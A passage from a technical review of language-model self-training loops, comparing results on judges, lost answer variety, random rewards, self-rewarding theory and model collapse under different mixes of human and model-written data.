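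| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.5% on MATH and 91.2% on GSM8K, so its answers could add little on GSM8K, the easier set. The three schedules ended within about two points of each other, roughly as the equations predict. The supply of outside answers was limited. A larger one might have helped more, but it would also have made the experiment look more like ordinary distillation.

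An answer key removes the judge's mistakes about final answers. Wu, Li and Liu (2024) used one in *Progress or Regress?* to train Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on everyday questions, mathematics and programming. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In later rounds, the model wrote 50 answers per problem and trained on its correct answers, on preference pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or on the two in alternation. Llama-2-7B rose from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K, but Llama-3-8B rose only from 44.2% to 46.4% on the programming problems.

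Even with correct labels, accuracy generally levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Errors by the judge can cause accuracy to level off, but removing its errors about final answers doesn't prevent this.

### Losing variety

In an experiment by Song and colleagues, pass@k at large k fell because of the judge's mistakes, not because repeated training by itself made the model's answers more alike. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with two other judges. With the true answers as judge, pass@k at large k did not fall. With the 72-billion-parameter model as judge, it fell again, because even this stronger judge approved some wrong answers and the model learned to give them.

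Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that the variety of Mistral-7B's answers fell from round to round when the labels were correct. They counted distinct sequences of words, compared the meanings of whole answers, and counted distinct equations in the mathematics. All three measures fell for both right and wrong answers. This need not contradict the other result, because a model can lose most of its ways of solving a problem and still have one that works.

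Sampling alone could produce such a loss. If a model uses a valid method in 1% of its solutions, there is a 61% chance that the method won't appear among 50 samples. Training on samples that lack it then makes the method rarer, so it is even less likely to appear in the next round. Drawing more samples or giving rare correct solutions more weight might slow this down, so it looks like a limit of the recipe, though neither group tested such a remedy.

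A loss of variety could matter on new problems, where the model's usual method may fail and a rarer one may work. It also leaves a judge with fewer meaningfully different answers to choose between.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

A loop that keeps every correct solution gets most of its training data from problems the model already solves well. If the model attempts each problem ten times, one it solves 90% of the time contributes about nine examples, and one it solves 10% of the time contributes about one. ReST-EM's original limit on correct solutions per problem reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

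*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied the imbalance in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model first learned from about 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It then made ten attempts at each remaining question, for which the loop had the answer but no worked solution. Most of the correct solutions were to easy questions. Even the largest model failed every attempt on more than 500 of roughly 8,300 medical questions.

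Their remedy, HSIR, makes use of failed attempts. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then talks itself out of it. HSIR finds that point by looking for the known answer in the text, cuts off the rest, and has the model give its final answer immediately. If that answer is right, the shortened solution joins the training data. HSIR also discards solutions that repeat themselves. These are the average accuracies over the three models and both tests:

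| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.45% | 64.31% | 65.06% | 64.82% |
| ReST-EM | 62.45% | 67.15% | 69.02% | 69.73% |
| HSIR | 62.45% | 69.16% | 70.68% | 71.33% |

HSIR finished 1.6 points above ReST-EM, but its gains shrank just as clearly. ReST-EM gained 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points in the three rounds, and HSIR gained 6.7, 1.5 and 0.7. Rebalancing mainly raised the first-round gain. This suggests that the imbalance lowers the score at which a loop levels off, but that something else makes the gains shrink.

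Both parts of the remedy seem to help. After one round with the smallest model, accuracy on MedQA was 41.6% with ReST-EM alone, 44.5% with the rescued solutions added, 42.7% with the repetition filter added, and 45.3% with both. But rescuing solutions requires an answer key, and it doesn't help with questions where no attempt mentions the right answer.

The averages also combine very different results for the two subjects. On MedQA, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 62.5% and ended at 61.6% with STaR, 65.3% with ReST-EM and 68.7% with HSIR. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all the training questions, it reached 74.0%. The model was therefore large enough to do better, and the loops levelled off because they could not produce the training data it needed. On GSM8K the order was reversed, with 87.8% from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 90.0% from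 ReST-EM and 91.4% from HSIR. Medical questions depend more on facts, so DeepSeek-R1's solutions probably helped more on MedQA because they supplied knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

### Better scores and worse performance elsewhere

A model's accuracy on the training task can keep rising while it gets worse at other things, which Wu and colleagues call self-improvement reversal. The falling variety of Mistral-7B's answers is one example. They also trained the model on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Repeated fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the algebra problems, as did alternating fine-tuning with preference training. Preference training alone raised accuracy but widened the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels.

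They conclude that the model was fitting easier problems at the expense of harder ones. Their measure alone isn't enough to establish this, because it can rise even when the model improves on both. It divides the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 22% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 0.60 to 0.63.

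Wu and colleagues also retested Mistral-7B as it was after the first fine-tuning, using test problems that it had failed and later versions had solved. Given up to 64 attempts, it solved nearly all of them, so the later rounds had mostly made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve. This is weak evidence for the everyday questions, which have five options, because 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

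Zhong and colleagues report a larger decline when a model is trained on one subject and tested on another. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with IRPO, an existing preference method, and tested it on MedQA. Its GSM8K score stayed near 92%, but its MedQA score fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. With HSIR's selection of solutions, MedQA accuracy stayed between 53.4% and 53.6%, so at least in this case, the decline came from the training method.

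Some of that decline may have come from the answer format rather than a loss of medical ability. GSM8K answers are numbers, MedQA answers are one of four options, and the scoring counted any response without a recognisable answer as wrong. A model trained on only one format could therefore lose marks on the other even if its medical ability hadn't changed. HSIR also changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the decline.

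### Running out of problems

A model learns less from a fixed set of problems as it gets better at solving them. Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards gets no signal from problems the model always solves. Fine-tuning on correct solutions has a similar weakness, because each round produces more solutions to problems the model could already solve.

The amounts of training data in Zhong and colleagues' experiments fit this description. ReST-EM collected 44,700 examples on average in the first round, 51,000 in the second and 53,600 in the third, so the increase fell from 6,300 to 2,600. IRPO trains on pairs made up of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The number of pairs rose from 22,700 to 27,500 and then dropped to 20,500, probably because the model no longer made mistakes on many of the questions.

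None of these experiments isolates the effect. A direct test would take a loop that had levelled off, replace its problems with new ones of the same difficulty, and change nothing else. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the slowdown comes from used-up problems and how much from lost variety.

Gains can also plateau well before the model has learned all it can from its problems. This happened in Wu and Raghunathan's run, where comments from a trained judge restarted learning. The model does eventually learn all it can from a given set, but adding harder problems, including ones it writes itself, can raise that limit.

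## What the starting model must already have

The same self-training loop can raise one model's accuracy by ten points and barely change another's. Size explains part of this difference, because small models often can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. But models of the same size with the same starting score can also respond very differently, so the loop's success also depends on properties of the starting model that a test score doesn't measure.

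### One loop, three model sizes

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, written mostly by researchers at Google, tests a closed loop on three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. It uses logic puzzles in which every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which from what the people say. Each puzzle has a single solution, and adding people makes it harder. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight.

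For each training puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. The researchers kept only the solutions on which enough verdicts agreed, then used DPO to train the model on pairs of approved and rejected solutions. For comparison, they also trained each model with labels from the true solutions.

| Model | Start | Trained on its own verdicts | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
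| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The 4B model's accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms, and the 12B model came close to the 27B one. The 4B model also improved from 10.3% to 17.5% on larger puzzles, with six to eight people, even though it hadn't trained on any of that size.

The third column shows results with the best of four cut-offs for how strongly the verdicts had to agree. The 4B model improved with all four, but the 1B model made a small gain only with the best one. The other three lowered its accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. That gain isn't reliable in a closed loop, which has no way to identify the best cut-off.

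The 1B model could learn from good labels. True labels raised its accuracy by 60% in relative terms, compared with 50% for the 4B model. What it mostly lacked was the ability to judge. The researchers tested both models as judges on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions:

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.02 |
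| 1B, after one round | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.14 |
| 4B, before training | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.10 |
| 4B, after one round | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.44 |

The researchers blame the small model's habit of rejecting right solutions, which leaves it with few good examples. But its bigger problem was that, before training, it accepted wrong solutions almost as often as right ones. (With only 100 solutions, neither model's starting index is clearly above zero.)

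More elaborate loops narrowed the gap to training on true labels but usually didn't close it. Three rounds took the 4B model to 44.1%. Training first on puzzles with two or three people and then on those with four or five took it to 44.8%, against 53.3% for the same sequence with true labels. The best result came from having the model criticise and revise its solutions, which brought the 12B model to 52.8%, less than a point below training on true labels. The same method left the 1B model at 7.8%. Revision can also break correct solutions. In 100 examples, one revision by the 4B model fixed 27 solutions and broke 12, but the 1B model broke about as many as it fixed.

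Even the successful loops mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve. The 4B model's pass@1 rose by 13 points over three rounds, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

### Is there a minimum starting accuracy?

The researchers suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. This is a guess from very few models, and no model in the Gemma series started between 7.8% and 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B, which they also tested, started at 17.3% and still rose to 19.4%, which is evidence against a sharp threshold.

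The threshold also depends on the mix of test puzzles. On puzzles with two or three people, the only kind used in training, the starting scores were 20.9% for the 1B model, 40.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62.0% for the 4B model. Testing the same models on only these small puzzles would have suggested a higher threshold.

A high starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain either. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts about solutions to 20,000 questions from a public reasoning collection, its score rose only from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and stayed at about 89% on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the model could not reliably judge solutions to these open-ended questions, but they did not isolate the cause.

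Starting accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a model will improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of models from the OLMo family, both saved during training, that each scored 3.5% on made-up arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

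### Habits such as checking and backtracking

A score can miss how a model approaches a problem. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

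Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, giving up on an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training began. Qwen checked and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama hardly did either at any point.

That is only a correlation, so they gave Llama the habits before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, demonstrated them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every demonstration ended in a wrong answer, so it wasn't just learning correct solutions from Claude. Extra length didn't explain the result either, because Llama stayed at 30 to 35% when the demonstrations contained only placeholder text of the same length.

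Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit, such as backtracking, only if the model sometimes shows it in an answer that earns a reward. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common and the other two rarer, presumably because those two helped less in this game.

Llama could also learn the habits from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as worked problems, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. Training on the same amount of text with few signs of the habits brought little improvement.

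So Llama's apparent ceiling was easy to raise, but the remedy came from outside the self-improvement loop. Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well, and both models were small. Checking and backtracking should matter less for questions that depend on knowing a fact, because a model can't find the answer by trying combinations.

### Skills that pretraining has to supply

It's hard to say what ordinary models learned in pretraining, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the data contained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters each) from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

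In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four ranges, the lowest with 7 to 10 operations and the highest with 17 to 20. On the kinds of problem that pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, reinforcement learning with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved.

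Zhang and colleagues conclude that training problems should be at the edge of what the model can do. This is consistent with how group-relative rewards work, since they give no signal on problems that the model always fails or always solves. The edge moves as the model improves, so they recommend choosing new problems periodically.

The second experiment tested how much a model needs to see of a subject in pretraining. The same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations from one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems from the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model did not learn to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

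The starting model therefore needed no examples of the complex problems, but it did need the basic pieces in the new setting, because reinforcement learning could combine them but not supply them. The 1% figure comes from one tiny model and one kind of problem, so we can't assume it holds for large models. The number of examples may matter rather than their share.

Developers can also add missing skills between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in a stage called mid-training, where the model keeps learning from a narrower selection of text. Zhang and colleagues tried different ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending most or all of it on mid-training worked best on new problems in that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a little mid-training followed by a lot of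 reinforcement learning did better, and beat reinforcement learning alone by a reported 10.8%. The advantage came partly from the worked solutions in the mid-training data, which a closed loop would not have.

### Why random rewards raise some models' scores

Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, but they can still improve its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

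One explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could write out the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and on an uncontaminated test only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

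Shao and colleagues point instead to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can change a probability. They suggest that clipping favours what the model already does often, which for this model includes reasoning in a style that resembles code. Others calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. A third explanation is that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident.

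Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. They also tested whether the quality of the model's answers was enough to explain the gains. They took one version of OLMo from the end of pretraining and another from early in mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. These are the averages over 16 runs:

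| Version in training | Starting accuracy | Gain with the earlier version's answers | Gain with the later version's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from identical training, so the difference must lie in the model itself as well as in its answers. The instructions in the prompt also mattered. Another version from mid-training improved in some runs even when random tokens replaced the question, as long as the prompt still asked it to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, it never improved by more than a few points.

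Mao and colleagues describe three stages in OLMo's development. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. In mid-training, some runs with random rewards also brought large gains. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked only once the model had learned the basic pieces.

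The largest gains in this work come from the best of many runs. One run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, but selecting the best run adds some.

In the voting experiment by Zuo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost 37 points on MATH-500 without an answer key. If random rewards can produce more than half that gain on the same model and test, voting may explain less of the improvement than it seems to.

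### Can more rounds make up for a weak start?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* claims that the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which seems to contradict the experiments. Its theorems concern a loop in which the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability. In these theorems, κ₀ measures how weak the starting model is. It is the coverage coefficient from the account of sharpening (the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's favourite answer).

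If a model gives each token of its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, κ₀ is about 8 for a 20-token answer and about 38,000 for a 100-token answer.

The first theorem covers a single round with n training examples. A round fails on a question if the updated model still gives its favourite answer a probability of 1/2 or less. In the hardest cases, whatever the training method, the share of questions on which this happens is at least about

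√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. (This and the next formula leave out constants and logarithmic factors.) Halving this minimum takes four times as many examples. If n is no larger than κ₀ · log|Π|, one round can't be relied on at all. But this is a worst case, and an easier problem may need far fewer examples.

The second theorem gives an upper limit after T rounds. The share of questions on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

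(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any question in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Only the second term in the square brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, the second term falls from 7.1 after one round to 2.1 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four, while the first term stays at 10.

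But the starting model also affects the first term. The definition of c includes the starting model's probabilities, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term cannot exceed the first. More rounds can therefore at most halve the limit. If the starting model gives its most likely answer a probability of one in a million on even one question, the first term is at least 1,000, however many rounds follow. The theorem is useful only if c is not tiny, which excludes many of the weak starting models that repeated rounds are supposed to improve.

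The proofs also assume that the set of possible models contains the ideal result of each update, and that the penalty β for moving away from the previous model is no larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, β can be at most about 0.01, and at that value the ideal update raises every probability to the power of 101 before rescaling. After one round, the model would give nearly all the probability to the answer that was most likely at the start, unless the second most likely answer was extremely close. The proofs cover finite sets of models and a simple linear class, and the researchers say extending them to transformers, the design behind modern language models, remains an open problem.

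The theory and the experiments measure different things, so they don't conflict. In the paper, the model's "optimal response" means its most probable answer, which may be wrong. A model that becomes wrongly certain that 17 × 24 is 308 can therefore count as a success under these theorems. The puzzle study measured accuracy, and its models judged solutions in writing instead of using log-probabilities, so it doesn't test the theorems.

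More rounds of self-improvement can raise a model's confidence where it is low, but they don't supply a judge, habit or arithmetic skill that the model lacks.

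## How the mix of human and model-written data changes the outcome

The best-known warnings about training models on their own output concern model collapse, the decline seen in loops that have no judge and discard the original data. Keeping that data prevents most of the decline, and adding fresh human data in every round lets the model keep learning. But nearly all of this research is about whether a model can avoid getting worse, not whether it can become better than its original data made it. For that kind of improvement, how the model's outputs are selected for training matters more than the mix of human and model-written data.

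### Model output alone

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in its data. Later, its outputs have little in common with the original data and usually vary much less.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the real articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the real one. They then fine-tuned a model on this dataset, had that model continue the same real blocks, and repeated the process.

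The measure of damage was perplexity on real text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that their perplexity rose to somewhere between 54 and 62. That is much worse than 34 but still well below 115, so these models had learned part of the task. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in each round's training set, the loss was minor, although those models also trained for ten passes instead of five.

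The damage is clearer in the text itself. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases roughly doubled perplexity, so repetition was not the cause of the decline.

Part of the decline may come from Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search, which favors highly probable continuations over unusual ones. Random sampling would probably have preserved more variety.

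Rare cases disappear first because every dataset is finite. If a word has probability q, the chance that it never appears among M sampled words is (1 − q)^M. With M = 1,000, a word with a probability of 1% almost always appears, but one with a probability of 0.1% is missing 37% of the time. A model that exactly copies the frequencies in its data then gives the missing word a probability of zero and never writes it again. The frequencies of the remaining words drift by chance, and after enough rounds only one word is left. The rare solution method in the earlier example disappears in the same way.

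Complete collapse can take a very long time, though. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. It also shows that when a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to n samples from the previous fit, the spread shrinks to zero in roughly n rounds, or about a million rounds with a million samples per round. Real language models may get worse much sooner, because they don't copy frequencies exactly and limits in their design and training add further errors.

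### Keeping the original data

In Shumailov's main experiment, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the data accumulates instead. They could answer exactly for linear regression, where each data point has the form

y = x · w* + noise

Here w* is the true relationship, and the noise has variance σ². Each round fits an estimate of w* to the data, then uses that estimate and fresh noise to generate new values of y for the same inputs x.

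Let w_n be the estimate after round n, and let e_n be the error that round n's noise would cause on its own. If new data replaces old data, each fit starts from the previous estimate and adds a full new error:

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n

If the data accumulates, the new estimate is the average of what each of the n batches would give alone. The first n − 1 batches average to w_(n−1), and the newest gives w_(n−1) + e_n, so

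w_n = [(n − 1) · w_(n−1) + w_(n−1) + e_n] / n = w_(n−1) + e_n / n

The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and dividing an error by n divides its variance by n². With d input variables and T data points per round, the expected squared error is therefore

- c · n if data is replaced
- c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulates

where c = σ²d / (T − d − 1) is the error of a model trained on the original data alone.

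Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in between, in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In units of c, the three cases compare as follows:

| Round | Data replaced | Growing, latest output only | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
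| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The last column has a limit because each term 1/i² after the first is smaller than 1/(i − 1) − 1/i. The intermediate terms cancel when those differences are added up, so the sum stays below 2. Its limit is π²/6. The middle column has no limit, so a larger dataset is not enough by itself, and the older data has to stay in it.

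When data accumulates, the error never falls below 1, the error of the model trained only on the original data. In this setting, every round of self-training makes the model worse, and accumulation only limits the total increase in error to 64%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say accumulation avoids model collapse because they define collapse as error that grows without bound. They warn that other researchers use the term for at least three other things, including the loss of all but a few kinds of output, which explains some of the disagreement in this field.

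They also trained small language models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "original" data therefore came from models. The error on test stories rose when each round's stories replaced the previous ones, and stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated. Later models in the accumulating runs also trained for more steps, so the drops in error are not good evidence of self-improvement. Sampling at a low temperature made the replacement runs decline faster, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

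Image models did less well. When data accumulated, the error of a model trained on photographs of faces still rose slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

### Fresh human data in every round

People and models both keep adding text to the web. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) study a similar loop, which they call contaminated recursive training. In each round, a fraction α of the new data is real and the current model generates the rest. All the data accumulates, and the model trains on it without labels that separate real data from generated data.

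Suppose that with only real data, the model's distance from the true distribution would shrink in proportion to n^(−p), where n is the number of samples. Wang and colleagues prove that after t rounds of the contaminated loop, the distance is at most proportional to

t^(−min(p, α))

with an extra factor of log t when p and α are equal. A rough calculation shows where α comes from. In round t, the new batch makes up about 1/t of all the data. The real part of it has no error, and the rest repeats the current error. The overall error therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1 − α/t, and multiplying these factors over many rounds gives roughly t^(−α).

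A common value of p is 1/2, which means halving the error takes four times as much data. If more than half of each batch is real, the bound shrinks at that rate. If only a tenth is real, halving the bound takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as many rounds. The model still approaches the truth, but so slowly that the guarantee has little practical value.

Learning could be faster than an upper bound suggests, but in at least one simple case it isn't. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out the exact rate for estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The estimate improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is model-written. Beyond that, the improvement slows as the share of real data falls.

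They also give an exact condition for recovering the true distribution. Each round has a product, which is the real share of the new batch times the batch's share of all the data so far. The loop recovers the true distribution if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the batch's share is about 1/t, so a constant real share gives a sum proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. The real share can fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. If it falls as fast as 1/t, the sum is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, and the loop never recovers the true distribution. Even then, the expected squared error of the mean stays below twice its value after the first round. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) similarly find that a model that predicts the next token can recover the true distribution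 even as the real share declines, if the samples are large enough.

These are theorems about simple settings. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers many kinds of model, but its assumptions exclude cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models. They therefore also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on test articles rose. With 10% real text in each round, the output stayed varied and perplexity kept falling.

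The model in the 10% run improved on its starting point, but it also saw about 5 million tokens of new human text. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on that text alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model-written 90% helped, hurt or had no effect. Their theorem suggests that model-written data can only slow learning. They also point out that if the real data has a constant bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution.

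### Does a loop degenerate as human data runs out?

Zenil (2026) argues that decline is inevitable once a model depends mostly on its own output. The argument appears in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, an early version of the sceptical paper on Shannon compressors. In each round, a share α_t of the training data is fresh and real, and the current model writes the rest. Zenil assumes that a truly self-improving system would have to stop relying on outside data, so α_t would fall to zero.

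One of his arguments concerns variety. With no real data, each finite sample misses some rare outputs, so the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) falls until it produces only a few. His other argument concerns accuracy. If μ_t is the model's average output in some numerical representation and μ_P is the true average, then

μ_(t+1) = (1 − α_t) · μ_t + α_t · μ_P + noise

The real data pulls the average back towards the truth when noise pushes it away. With a constant real share of 10%, the variance of μ_t settles at about 5 times the variance of one round's noise. With 1%, it settles at about 50 times, and with no real data it keeps growing. The model therefore drifts away from the truth as α_t approaches zero.

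This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, whose result allows the share of real data to fall to zero without collapse. But the two treat old data differently. Zenil's loop trains only on fresh data and the current model's output, so each round's noise has its full effect. When data accumulates, the noise from round t has only about 1/t of its usual effect, and the drift stays bounded. Zenil's argument that collapse is inevitable would therefore no longer hold if the loop kept its old data.

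| Analysis | Old data | Fresh real data | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded | None | Variety falls to zero |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | None | Error levels off above the original |
| Wang and colleagues | Kept | Constant share | Model approaches the truth, slowly if the share is small |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | Share can fall slowly | Model approaches the truth |
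| Zenil | Discarded | Share falls to zero | Model drifts away from the truth |

Zenil accepts that a constant real share would lead an ideal model to the truth even without accumulation. So all five analyses are compatible.

None of these theorems includes a judge, which limits how far they apply to self-improvement. Zenil discusses judges in a remark but proves nothing about them. He exempts loops in which a formal, executable environment decides what is correct, and argues that any learned judge would collapse too. Experimental results are more mixed, since imperfect judges have improved models before the judges' errors began to do harm. Entropy can also fall without a decline in ability. In the sharpening example, accuracy rose while the model's answers lost all their variety.

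### A test on larger models

Studies that report collapse mostly train small models on unselected text and measure perplexity. Studies that report self-improvement train larger models on carefully selected text and measure task scores. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used larger models with a simple self-training loop to test which of these differences matter.

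They started from OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens, and they continued its pretraining on that text. The model wrote with no prompt or continued the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. These are the average scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
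|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average fell in every round, so small models and the choice of perplexity as a measure can't explain all the earlier reports of decline. Perplexity on the original corpus also rose in all but one case. The exception was the 13B model's first round without a prompt, when perplexity improved from 9.6 to 9.3, but it rose to 10.0 a round later. Still, the average dropped by one or two points over three rounds, which is slow compared with the decline in the jackrabbit example.

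To check that the training settings weren't to blame, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of pretraining. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6. The 13B model's stayed at 65.3, so its result shows that training on its own text did harm, but not that additional ordinary text would have helped.

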